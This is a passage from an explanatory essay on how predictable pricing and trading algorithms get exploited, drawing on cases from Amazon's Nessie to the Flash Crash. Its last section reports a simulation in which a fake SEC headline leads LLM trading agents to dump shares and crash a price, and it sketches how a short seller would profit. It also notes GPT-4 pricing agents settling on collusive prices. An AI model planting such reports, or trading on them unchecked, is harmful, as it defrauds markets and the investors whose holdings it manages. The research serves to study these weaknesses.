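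The FTC also alleges that Amazon paused Nessie during the holiday season and its Prime Day sales, when the media and the public were paying more attention. Amazon stopped using it in 2019, but in January 2022 a senior executive asked about reviving it.

Amazon disputes this account. Hadero (2023), in *Amazon collected $1 billion in extra profits using algorithm*, quotes a spokesman who said Nessie was meant to stop price matching when "prices became so low that they were unsustainable". He also said Nessie covered only some products, didn't work as intended, and ended years ago. Price matching can cause that problem, since a store that copies the lowest price it finds will also copy a competitor's mistake. But the FTC alleges that Nessie raised prices on products that Amazon was already selling at a profit.

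Amazon also argued in court that the law doesn't punish a firm for setting its own prices just because others respond without any agreement. Judge John Chun let the claim proceed in the U.S. District Court's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). He relied on an earlier ruling that parallel pricing without an agreement can be unfair if a firm has an anticompetitive purpose or no legitimate reason of its own. Chun had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true, and he found that the FTC's allegation that Amazon had targeted products whose sellers matched its prices was enough to suggest such a purpose. Legal Newsline reported that in March 2025 he rejected claims about Nessie that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had brought under their consumer protection laws.

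The case had still not gone to trial in December 2026. Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* that the two sides filed their answers to each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November, with replies due on 23 December. Chun will hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. That date may be pushed back, because a state judge in California has called the planned January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

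### Who was exploited?

In an invented example, two stores each buy a kettle for $16 and sell it for $20. The larger store then raises its price to $21, and the smaller store's algorithm may or may not follow.

| | Larger store's sales | Larger store's profit | Smaller store's sales | Smaller store's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | 100 | $400 | 100 | $400 |
| Only the larger store charges $21 | 76 | $380 | 122 | $488 |
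| Both charge $21 | 96 | $480 | 96 | $480 |

The larger store gains $80 if the smaller one follows and loses $20 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of being followed, the larger store breaks even when 80*p* = 20(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20%. The FTC alleges that Amazon considered the risk worthwhile if other stores followed at least 20% of the time. That threshold makes sense if a successful price rise earns at least four times as much as a failed one loses. A store loses little from a failed rise if it can quickly lower its price again.

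The smaller store also gains $80 by following. It would have gained $88 by staying at $20, so its algorithm acted slightly against the store's interest. But if fewer than 20 customers had switched to it, following would have been its best response. The customers lose, since 192 of them pay an extra dollar and eight no longer buy a kettle.

The FTC likewise treats shoppers as the victims, noting that the $1 billion leaves out what they overpaid at stores that matched Amazon's prices. ITIF (2024), a think tank critical of the case, describes the claim as alleging "tacit coordination with rivals". On that reading, the matching stores look more like Amazon's partners than its victims, although they may not have known that Amazon was predicting their behaviour.

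### Working out a rule from its responses

Nessie only had to estimate how likely other stores were to follow, but some pricing rules are simple enough to work out exactly. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. He tracked their prices for several days and found that one seller always charged 0.9983 times the second seller's price, while the second charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. The more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before the sellers corrected their prices.

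Unlike Eisen, who could only watch, a competitor can run experiments. Suppose a store sets its price *r* by the rule *r* = *a* + *bp*, where *p* is the competitor's price. If the store charges $19 when the competitor charges $20, and $22 when the competitor charges $24, the competitor can calculate that *b* = 0.75 and *a* = $4. Real rules may also depend on stock, the time of day and other stores' prices, so working them out takes more tests, which the competitor can spread over all the stores that use the same rule.

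Knowing the rule can change which price is most profitable. Suppose two stores each buy toasters for $10, and each store's weekly sales are

50 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (the other store's price).

If each store sets its price independently, both charge $20, sell 30 toasters and earn $300. If one charges $21 while the other stays at $20, its sales fall to 27 and its profit to $297. But if the second store always matches the first store's price immediately, the first store sells 50 − *p* toasters at price *p* and its profit is (*p* − 10)(50 − *p*). This profit is highest at $30, where each store sells 20 toasters and earns $400.

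The first store has chosen its best response to a known rule, and customers pay 50% more without any agreement between the stores. The second store could earn more for a while by undercutting the $30 price, but if it were known for doing so, the first store would have no reason to charge $30.

A matching rule also makes price cuts less rewarding. The FTC alleges that Amazon normally matched the lowest price it found but never undercut it, and that it copied increases as automatically as cuts. A store that cut its price to win customers from Amazon would therefore keep its advantage only until Amazon's next price update. Chun's order quotes a former Amazon executive as saying the company designed the system to avoid a "perfectly competitive market".

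Two theoretical papers suggest that this effect is quite general. *Pricing with Algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models two sellers who each choose a rule for responding to the other's price and can revise it only occasionally. Both sellers always earned more than they would under ordinary competition, and at least one earned close to a monopolist's profit or more. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that some online retailers can update their prices much more often than others. In their model, a slower store knows that a faster one will respond to any price it sets, so it has less to gain from a low price. Simple algorithms can therefore raise prices even if no firm is trying to collude.

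### Leading an algorithm that learns

Many algorithms learn from their results instead of following a fixed rule. A common standard for them is *no-regret learning*, which means doing about as well in the long run as the best single fixed action would have done. An algorithm's regret after *T* rounds is the total reward that action would have earned minus the total reward the algorithm received. A no-regret learner's expected regret grows more slowly than *T*, so its expected regret per round shrinks towards zero.

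Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a rival facing a no-regret learning algorithm can always earn about as much per round as it could by committing to a mixed strategy. Against some of these algorithms, it can earn more.

Those learners are *mean-based*. They rarely choose an action whose total past reward is well below another action's. Several widely used learning algorithms have this property. A rival that can estimate the totals can predict the next choice, even if the algorithm is partly random.

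The paper proves this with a small game. The rival picks a row, the learner picks a column, and the table lists the rival's payoff first. Where the table gives the learner 0.1, the paper uses a number that can be arbitrarily small.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The rival would earn 2 if it played Bottom while the learner played Right, but it can't achieve this through commitment. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the rival loses 2 per round. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whatever the learner plays, so the most it can earn by commitment is 0.

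The rival can do better by changing its behaviour partway through the game. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and, for simplicity, the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far. The rival plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The next table shows what each column would have earned the learner by then.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
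|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | game over |

In the first half, the learner comes to favour Left. When the rival switches to Bottom, Left soon loses its lead and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best choice in every round, but it did so badly in the first half that its total doesn't catch up until the game ends. The rival earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of 900, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. Deng and colleagues show that this average approaches 1 in a long game as the 0.1 shrinks towards zero.

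The learner's guarantee has held, because it ends with a total of 0 and no single column would have earned it more. Like the store that matched the kettle price, it is no worse off than when it started, but it missed the 450 points it could have earned by switching to Middle in time.

The same plan works against every mean-based learner, so a rival can reuse it against stores that buy mean-based pricing software from different companies. The transfer rate is therefore close to 1.

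Using this against a real store would be harder because the rival sees the store's prices but not its profits, and changes in demand would disturb the totals the rival is trying to steer. Practising on its own copy of the software would help the rival.

### Selling to a learning buyer

A seller can use a similar approach against an algorithm that bids for goods. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018), Braverman and colleagues studied one seller and one buyer who trade repeatedly, with the item's value to the buyer changing at random each round. As Deng and colleagues explain, the seller can always earn at least as much as from the best possible single auction, whichever no-regret algorithm the buyer uses. If the algorithm is mean-based, the seller can earn more by designing the auction to exploit it, and Braverman and colleagues showed that the seller's revenue can come close to the item's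 full average value to the buyer.

Suppose an item is worth $10 to the buyer in half of the rounds and $20 in the other half. At a fixed price of $10, the seller makes a sale every round, and the buyer keeps an average of $5 per round. At a fixed price of $20, the seller makes a sale in half of the rounds. The seller earns an average of $10 per round at either price. Against a mean-based buyer, the seller could earn almost $15 per round and leave the buyer with almost nothing.

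The paper also describes a no-regret algorithm that prevents this, so that the seller can do no better than with the best single auction. A firm that buys through an algorithm therefore needs to know more than whether the algorithm is no-regret.

### A stronger standard limits the gain

The ordinary no-regret standard is weak because it compares the algorithm only with a single action played in every round. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm meets a stricter test. For each action, the test checks whether a different one would have done better in the rounds where the algorithm chose that action.

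The learner in the example fails this test. It chose Right in the last 450 rounds and earned nothing, whereas Middle would have earned it 450. An algorithm that met the stricter standard would have moved to Middle long before the end, and the rival would then have lost 2 per round.

Deng and colleagues prove that against any no-swap-regret algorithm, a rival's average payoff per round can exceed its commitment payoff only by an amount that shrinks towards zero. They group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for instance, the rival played some mixture of Top and Bottom. Because the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be close to its best response to that mixture. The rival could therefore have got about the same result by committing to the mixture in advance, so its average in those rounds can't be much above the commitment payoff. The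 same is true for the learner's other actions, and therefore for the whole game.

A rival also can't earn more than its commitment payoff in two other cases, even if the learner meets only the ordinary standard. These are games like matching pennies, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and games in which the learner has only two actions. For example, suppose a buyer values an item at $10 and can only buy or decline. A seller could give the item away for 500 rounds and then charge $20 for the next 500. The buyer would keep buying until its losses canceled its earlier gains. The seller would earn $10,000, the same as by charging $10 in all 1,000 rounds.

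Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so this protection is available. The rival can still get its commitment payoff, which is often more than it would get if both sides chose at the same time. In the toaster example, a store could still gain by announcing a high price and sticking to it.

### When competitors share the algorithm

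With Nessie, one store had to predict what other stores' algorithms would do. If competing firms all use the same vendor's software, they don't need to predict each other's responses, because the vendor controls them all. Their customers may then pay more even if no outsider exploits the algorithm.

In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated that coordination through such software raised rents by about $25 a month in affected homes. They also found that landlords who used it responded faster to the market, including by lowering rents in a downturn.

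The Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, in which the company admits no wrongdoing. Under its terms, RealPage's software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and the company may train its models on private data only if that data is at least a year old. RealPage must also change features that limited rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. The terms restrict the use of landlords' data but don't stop competing landlords from using the same software. New York went further in October 2025 with a law against software that coordinates rents among landlords, including software that relies only on public data.

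The toaster example shows why identical software can raise prices even without private data. Suppose the vendor of both stores' pricing software considers raising their price from $20 to $21. If it tries the change in one store, that store's profit falls from $300 to $297 while the other's rises to $320, so the vendor would reject the change. If it updates both stores at once, each earns $319, so the change looks like an improvement. The vendor could repeat this until both stores charged $30, without intending to restrict competition. It would avoid this outcome if it tested each change on a random selection of stores, so that competitors often had different versions.

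Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, gives a reason to doubt that vendors would go this far. A vendor makes money by selling its software, so it cares how much more a firm earns with the software than without it. A store that could earn more by undercutting the software's users has little reason to buy it. In Harrington's model, the software doesn't reduce competition, but it makes prices respond more strongly to changes in demand, and customers still end up worse off.

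### Do different algorithms mean lower prices?

Differences between algorithms can protect customers by making it more likely that at least one store keeps its price low. Suppose three stores each follow a competitor's price rise half of the time. If their algorithms decide independently, all three follow only one time in eight, and otherwise shoppers can still find the old price. If the stores share one policy that responds the same way for each of them, all three follow half of the time. A competitor that needed at least a 20% chance of all three following would raise its price only in the second case.

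Evidence from German petrol stations is consistent with this. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted a pricing algorithm. The team inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, so the result doesn't show whether the two used the same software. Any two algorithms might have had this effect.

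In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated competition between identical learning algorithms. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. This took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it is less clear how often it would happen in a real market.

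LLMs need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pricing agents based on GPT-4 competed with each other and quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in their instructions had a large effect on those prices, which were higher when the agents were warned against actions that would undermine profits than when they were told that a lower price usually wins more sales. How strongly two stores that use the same model compete may therefore depend on what each tells it to do.

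But making the algorithms different can also raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studied a market in which one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm and a second seller chooses its prices with that algorithm in mind. Prices rose to near the monopoly level, even though neither seller threatened to punish the other for undercutting. The second seller does well by charging high prices most of the time, because the algorithm then learns to charge high prices too, since it can still win the sale.

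In Brown and MacKay's model, too, prices rise partly because one store can respond faster than another. Variety among stores therefore helps customers if some refuse to follow a price rise, but not if one can predict the others and set its price accordingly.

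## What have predictable trading rules cost those who used them?

Investors have followed mechanical trading rules for decades, so financial markets offer the longest record of what predictability costs. Other traders have often profited by working out a rule or reading a published schedule. But announcing a trade can also lower its cost by attracting people willing to take the other side.

### The robot that moved its prices after every trade

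In late 2007 two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other noticed the same weakness in an algorithm belonging to Timber Hill, a company that specialised in automated trading. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, describes the weakness.

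Timber Hill was a market maker. Its algorithm, which the court calls a robot, offered to buy and sell certain shares all day and earned the difference between its two prices. It raised both prices when someone bought from it and lowered them when someone sold to it. Its weakness was that it did this even for very small trades.

In the following invented example, the robot moves its prices by one krone after each trade.

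| Robot buys at | Robot sells at | What the trader does | Trader's cash, in kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 101 | buys 1,000 shares | −101,000 |
| 100 | 102 | buys 10 | −1,020 |
| 101 | 103 | buys 10 | −1,030 |
| 102 | 104 | buys 10 | −1,040 |
| 103 | 105 | buys 10 | −1,050 |
| 104 | 106 | sells 1,000 | +104,000 |
| 103 | 105 | sells 40 | +4,120 |
| | | **Total** | **+2,980** |

The trader makes 3,000 kroner on the first 1,000 shares and loses only 20 on the 40 shares that pushed the price up. If the robot had moved its prices by one krone per 1,000 shares traded, the small purchases would hardly have moved them, and the trader would have lost more than 1,000 kroner.

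Larsen and Veiby also did the reverse, driving the price down with small sales before buying shares back. They had to finish within minutes and choose shares that few others traded, because another buyer or seller could have disrupted the pattern. The prosecution counted 42 occasions for one trader and 30 for the other, and put their total gains at about 399,000 kroner before fees, or roughly 5,500 kroner per occasion.

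These are small sums, but finding the exploit took almost no effort. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age. The exploit worked on at least three companies' shares because the robot followed the same rule for each.

A court in Oslo convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

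All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation. The majority acquitted the men, with some doubt, under an unwritten exception for conduct that the law was not meant to punish. It noted that they had traded openly, given no false information and done little harm to the wider market. It also reasoned that if a better algorithm would cost more, a firm may sensibly choose an imperfect one and accept that others will profit from it.

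The dissenting judges replied that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the robot repeated its mistake for months. They thought the men should have reported the weakness to the regulator. *Robotsaken*, a set of slides by the prosecutor (Knudsen, 2012), lists as an open question whether a regulator could make such traders give up their gains.

### Two theories of announced trades

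Larsen and Veiby had to discover the robot's rule, but many investment funds publish theirs. A fund might announce that it will buy certain shares at the end of a certain day. Economists have two main theories of what happens next.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) argue in *Predatory Trading* that when one trader has to sell, other traders will sell at the same time, then buy back at a lower price. In their numerical example, one trader must sell eight shares, and a second trader, who also owns eight, knows this. The price starts at 116 and falls by one for each share sold.

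If the second trader does nothing, the price falls to 108 and the first trader gets an average of 112 per share. If both sell at the same time, the price falls to 100 and each gets an average of 108. The second trader can then buy eight shares back as the price rises from 100 to 108, at an average of 104, for a profit of 4 per share, or 32 in total. The first trader receives 32 less than by selling alone.

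Competition among predators reduces the damage, because a predator that waits for the lowest price risks letting the others buy first. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also model a market in which a third of the traders must sell and the rest prey on them. Their formulas imply that, with the traders' total holdings held constant, the price falls 3.3 below its final level with two predators, 0.8 below with six, and 0.3 below with eighteen. If the traders who aren't forced to sell have enough spare money, they don't sell and start buying immediately.

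The second theory predicts that announcing a trade usually saves money. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, give two reasons. An announcement gives buyers and sellers time to gather, and it can show that the trader has no secret information. Suppose a share seems to be worth $100, but one in ten large sellers knows it is worth $90. A dealer who can't tell which sellers know this will offer at most $99. A fund can hope to get the full $100 if it sells only because its published rules require it to.

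The two theories differ partly because of what they leave out. Admati and Pfleiderer's model has only one trading period, so nobody can trade ahead of the announced order. Brunnermeier and Pedersen assume that a trade's effect on the price lasts until someone reverses the trade.

Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, connect the theories by asking how quickly prices recover after a large trade. If prices recover quickly, a trader who knows about an upcoming sale earns most by selling some shares beforehand and buying during the sale. This spreads the selling over a longer period, so the seller who announced it gets a better price. In their model, even a single well-informed trader helps the seller if prices recover fast enough. Competition among several well-informed traders helps unless the effects on prices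 are entirely permanent.

### Funds that roll their contracts

Commodity funds offer a good test because they have to make large trades on a known schedule. A fund that tracks the price of oil usually holds futures, which are contracts to buy oil in a particular month. To avoid taking delivery, the fund sells each contract before it expires and buys a later one, which traders call "rolling".

Bessembinder and colleagues studied the United States Oil Fund, which held more than $4.2 billion by early 2009 and published the dates on which it would replace its expiring futures contracts with later ones. A trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was very easy to make money by trading against the fund.

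The team examined individual orders around 12 monthly rolls from March 2008 to February 2009. Trading conditions were slightly better on roll days than on other days. The gap between the best buying and selling prices for the expiring contract narrowed from 1.17 to 1.13 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The number of accounts offering to trade the next contract rose from 860 to 1,416. The temporary effect of a burst of orders on prices faded within about three minutes.

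Some traders sold the expiring contract before the fund did, but they then bought while the fund was selling, as the team's theory predicts. The team found no increase in predatory trading, in which traders sell alongside the fund.

The fund still paid about 25 basis points per roll, or about 3% a year, based on prices from 2006 to 2013. The next contract became more expensive relative to the expiring one in the days before and during the roll, but this change was gone by the time the old contract expired. The reversal suggests that the change came from the fund paying others to absorb its trades rather than from news about oil, which could have had a lasting effect.

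Mou (2011), in *Limits to Arbitrage and Commodity Index Investment*, reached a similar figure for investors in broader commodity indexes, who also roll on a known schedule. The price impact of these rolls cost them an average of 3.6% a year between January 2000 and March 2010. Anyone who traded ahead of the rolls could have earned unusually high and steady profits.

The two studies therefore differ less on the cost than on how to interpret it. Mou calls the price pattern an anomaly that traders could exploit, while Bessembinder and colleagues consider the cost moderate for such large trades. Neither study includes data on the same fund making the same trades in secret, so neither shows how much of the cost came from the announcement.

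Mou also found that trading ahead became less profitable as more money went into it, and more profitable as index funds grew relative to the market. This fits Brunnermeier and Pedersen's prediction about competition.

Other studies have found no such cost. *Bubbles, Food Prices, and Speculation* examined 12 agricultural markets and estimated that rolls by index investors moved relative prices opposite to the expected direction in all 12, though the effect was statistically significant in only five. Bessembinder and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Hans Stoll and Robert Whaley that found little or no price effect across a wide range of commodities.

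### Funds that hide their trades

Share index funds provide the missing comparison, because some announce their trades and others don't. Li, in *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?*, used data from 2012 to 2020 to study 732 US exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors can buy and sell on a stock exchange. These funds hold the shares in an index, such as the S&P 500, and must trade whenever the index changes.

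Li sorted the funds into three groups. The largest, with 56% of the funds, tracked public indexes that announced their changes at least five days ahead. These funds made every trade on the day of the change, at the closing price. In the five days before they traded, prices moved against them by an average of 67 basis points, so a $100 share they planned to buy would cost $100.67. Earlier studies had found costs of about 10 to 24 basis points for other institutions' trades of roughly similar size.

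A second group, 7% of the funds, published their holdings only once a month and spread their trades over about ten days. Sixteen of them tracked the same indexes as 16 funds in the first group, and compared with those funds, they saved 34 basis points per trade.

The remaining 37% tracked indexes that they or their affiliates had designed, so outsiders couldn't be sure which shares they would buy. This group saved 30 basis points per trade compared with the first group.

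| Investor | Cost of predictable trades, in basis points | Cost per year, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| United States Oil Fund | 25 per roll | about 300 |
| Commodity index investors | about 30 per month | 360 |
| ETFs that announce their trades | 67 per trade | about 21 |
| Extra cost of announcing, compared with funds that hide what they buy | 30 per trade | 9.6 |

The yearly costs differ so much because the oil fund replaced its whole portfolio 12 times a year, while a typical ETF replaced about 16% of its holdings. At 16% turnover, an extra 30 basis points on each purchase and sale comes to 0.16 × 2 × 30 = 9.6 basis points a year. This is small, but it is nearly two-thirds of the funds' average annual fee of 15.1 basis points.

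An investor would struggle to notice this loss. Managers try to match the index's return as closely as possible, and the index uses the closing price on the day of the change. A fund that buys at that price therefore matches its index even when the price is inflated. A fund that trades earlier or later at a better price will differ slightly from its index, so the predictable funds can look better run.

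The saving of 34 basis points doesn't measure secrecy alone, because those funds also traded more slowly. Li acknowledged the differences in both secrecy and speed in Financial Advisor's *Brace for the most expensive manic minutes of the trading year*. The funds with their own indexes are a better comparison on speed, since they usually traded in a single day like the first group, but they bought different shares.

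The saving might also shrink if every fund bought early, because the price would rise sooner. A fund that buys early benefits partly because other funds push the price up later.

Fund companies have defended their methods. BlackRock's Samantha Merwin told Financial Advisor that openness helps market makers supply the shares that funds need. Gordon's *ETF industry hits back at claim index rebalances kill returns* reports that industry experts said Li had overlooked ways managers can keep costs down. But few managers seem to have used the most obvious one, since 93% of the funds in Li's data completed each change within one day at the closing price.

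Some fund companies hide when they will trade. Bessembinder and colleagues note that when Vanguard moved an emerging-markets fund to a new index, it withheld the exact dates to protect investors from front-running, or trading ahead of a known order.

### Why some announced trades cost more

The evidence partly supports both theories. The oil fund attracted more trading partners by announcing its trades, but the share funds that announced theirs paid more than those that didn't. A fund seems to lose most when it has to trade a large amount at a fixed moment and few others are competing to trade with it.

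*On the hidden costs of passive investing (2025)* models a game between an index fund and a trader who anticipates the fund's purchases. In the model, a fund that waits for the closing price on the day the index changes pays hundreds of basis points more than one that buys gradually. This theoretical figure is much larger than the 34 basis points that Li measured. Some exchanges end their closing auctions at a random moment, but other traders still have several days to prepare if a fund has announced the day of its trades.

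NTU's *Timing is Everything* (2025) reports that traders who anticipate changes to the indexes of MSCI, a large index company, make higher profits in Asia-Pacific and emerging markets than in North America. This may be because fewer traders compete for these profits outside North America, though shares there may also be harder to trade.

An announcement also helps only if others believe that the trader has no private information and can afford to wait. Traders running out of money can't wait, so announcing a sale mainly tells others when to trade against them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the official US report on the October 1987 stock market crash, which described this problem. Many institutions used "portfolio insurance", a rule that made them sell as prices fell. Other investors anticipated these sales and sold first, which pushed prices down further and triggered more selling under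 the rule.

### August 2007: losses without an attacker

Funds with similar rules can also hurt one another even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical rules to choose shares, suffered unusually large losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated these losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*

Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple rule of the kind the funds used. It bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The rule lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. With the amount of borrowing they thought typical, the first three days would have cost a fund about a quarter of its capital.

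They attribute this to at least one large fund closing its positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Suppose two funds both own share A and have bet against share B. When the first fund closes its positions, it sells A and buys B, which lowers A's price and raises B's. The second fund loses on both. If it has borrowed heavily, it may have to close its own positions, which causes further losses for anyone who holds similar ones.

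Friday's rebound supports this explanation, because prices would probably not have recovered so quickly if bad news about the companies had caused the fall. But the explanation is still inferred from simulated trades. It does not require anyone to have deliberately exploited the first sale, although someone who knew about that sale could have profited by trading ahead of it.

Competition had also made the funds more fragile. The simulated rule's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money went into similar strategies. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing more, but this increased their losses when others sold. The funds formed a monoculture even though they had separate owners and wrote their own programs. LLM trading agents from different vendors might do the same if they learned similar strategies.

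### The Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. There is only weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that one man caused the crash by exploiting other people's algorithms.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint explanation that September. It focused on an investment company that used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was about 900. High-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

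In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone accepted them. Many algorithms treat a large number of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall, so they sell too. A spoofer can then buy at the lower price and cancel the false orders.

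Spoofing, like the Norwegian scheme, exploits a predictable reaction. But Larsen and Veiby made real trades and sometimes lost money on them, while a spoofer places orders hoping that nobody will accept them. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016 and agreed to give up about $12.9 million in profits.

Sarao pleaded guilty, but whether he helped cause the crash is disputed. According to the CFTC, his program's orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders at times that day, and the program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. The agency argued that this contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers that preceded the crash. But the program cancelled its orders about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point, and Sarao had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin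 later analysed detailed records of the day's orders and concluded that his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash. They attributed it mainly to the investment company's large sale in a market that was already under strain.

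## What happens when many AI traders react to the same false signal?

The Norwegian day traders had to place real orders to make Timber Hill's robot change its prices. If an AI trader reads the news, someone may be able to make it sell just by publishing a false report. If thousands of AI traders share a policy, the same report may make them all sell at once.

Researchers have studied this almost entirely in simulations. In the most detailed one, a few hundred AI traders that read the same fake headline crashed the price of a thinly traded stock. Mixing different models did little to prevent this, but automatic limits outside the models worked well.

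### Three models and five false reports

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first tested how LLMs respond to false news, using Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and had to buy, sell or hold. The model saw recent prices and, in half of the cases, an unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company's accounts. The researchers also varied how much the price had just moved and whether the position had already lost money. Each model made 324 decisions.

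With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the headline, the models behaved very differently from each other. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new.

Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The table shows how often each model sold.

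| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release about the technology company Emulex (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account (2013) | at most 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | at most 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

The researchers replaced Barack Obama's name in the original Associated Press tweet with "the President". When they left the name in, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini seems to have recognized a famous hoax without becoming any more careful about unconfirmed news. Luna was more careful and nearly always replied that the Associated Press and Pentagon reports needed confirmation, but it treated the Emulex press release as true.

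Some exploits therefore transfer between these models better than others. The Eli Lilly tweet reliably fooled only Gemini, while the press release fooled all three models every time. An attacker who can test several false reports on each model would choose one like the press release.

### How the sales cause a crash

The researchers put these decisions into a simulated market with one stock, worth $100, that trades for an hour. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each AI agent starts with 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading agent, took to make a decision. The agents act at different moments within those four minutes. The fake SEC headline appears ten minutes into the hour.

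Wang and Saxena count a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline barely moved the price in a market without AI agents. When the market included DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by an average of 9.6%.

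The speed of the sales matters as much as their size. In this market, value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Selling 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, so the price should settle about 200/80 = $2.50, or 2.5%, below $100. In the simulation, it fell 2.6%.

Four hundred agents together also hold 120,000 shares. The headline reaches 14 in 15 of the agents, and if those agents all sell within four minutes, they sell about 467 shares a second. The same calculation gives a fall of $5.83. The simulated fall was larger, probably because each agent sells its whole position in one order and each order moves the price more once the price starts to swing.

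The price recovered within minutes, as prices did after the 2010 Flash Crash, but the agents' users had already lost money. In runs with 400 DeepSeek agents, the agents sold 63% of their users' shares for at least 5% less than they were worth.

An ordinary sale can trigger a crash even without a false headline. A sale of 120,000 shares, which lowered the price by 2.6% on its own, caused a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. The agents sold because the price was falling, which made it fall further. Luna agents ignored price changes and did not add to the fall.

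### How a short seller profits

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Suppose an attacker sells 1,000 borrowed shares at $100, posts the fake headline, and buys the shares back at $93 while the agents are selling. The attacker makes $7,000, minus the cost of borrowing. The simulation didn't include a short seller, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could earn. Buying back a large number of shares would push the price up and reduce the profit.

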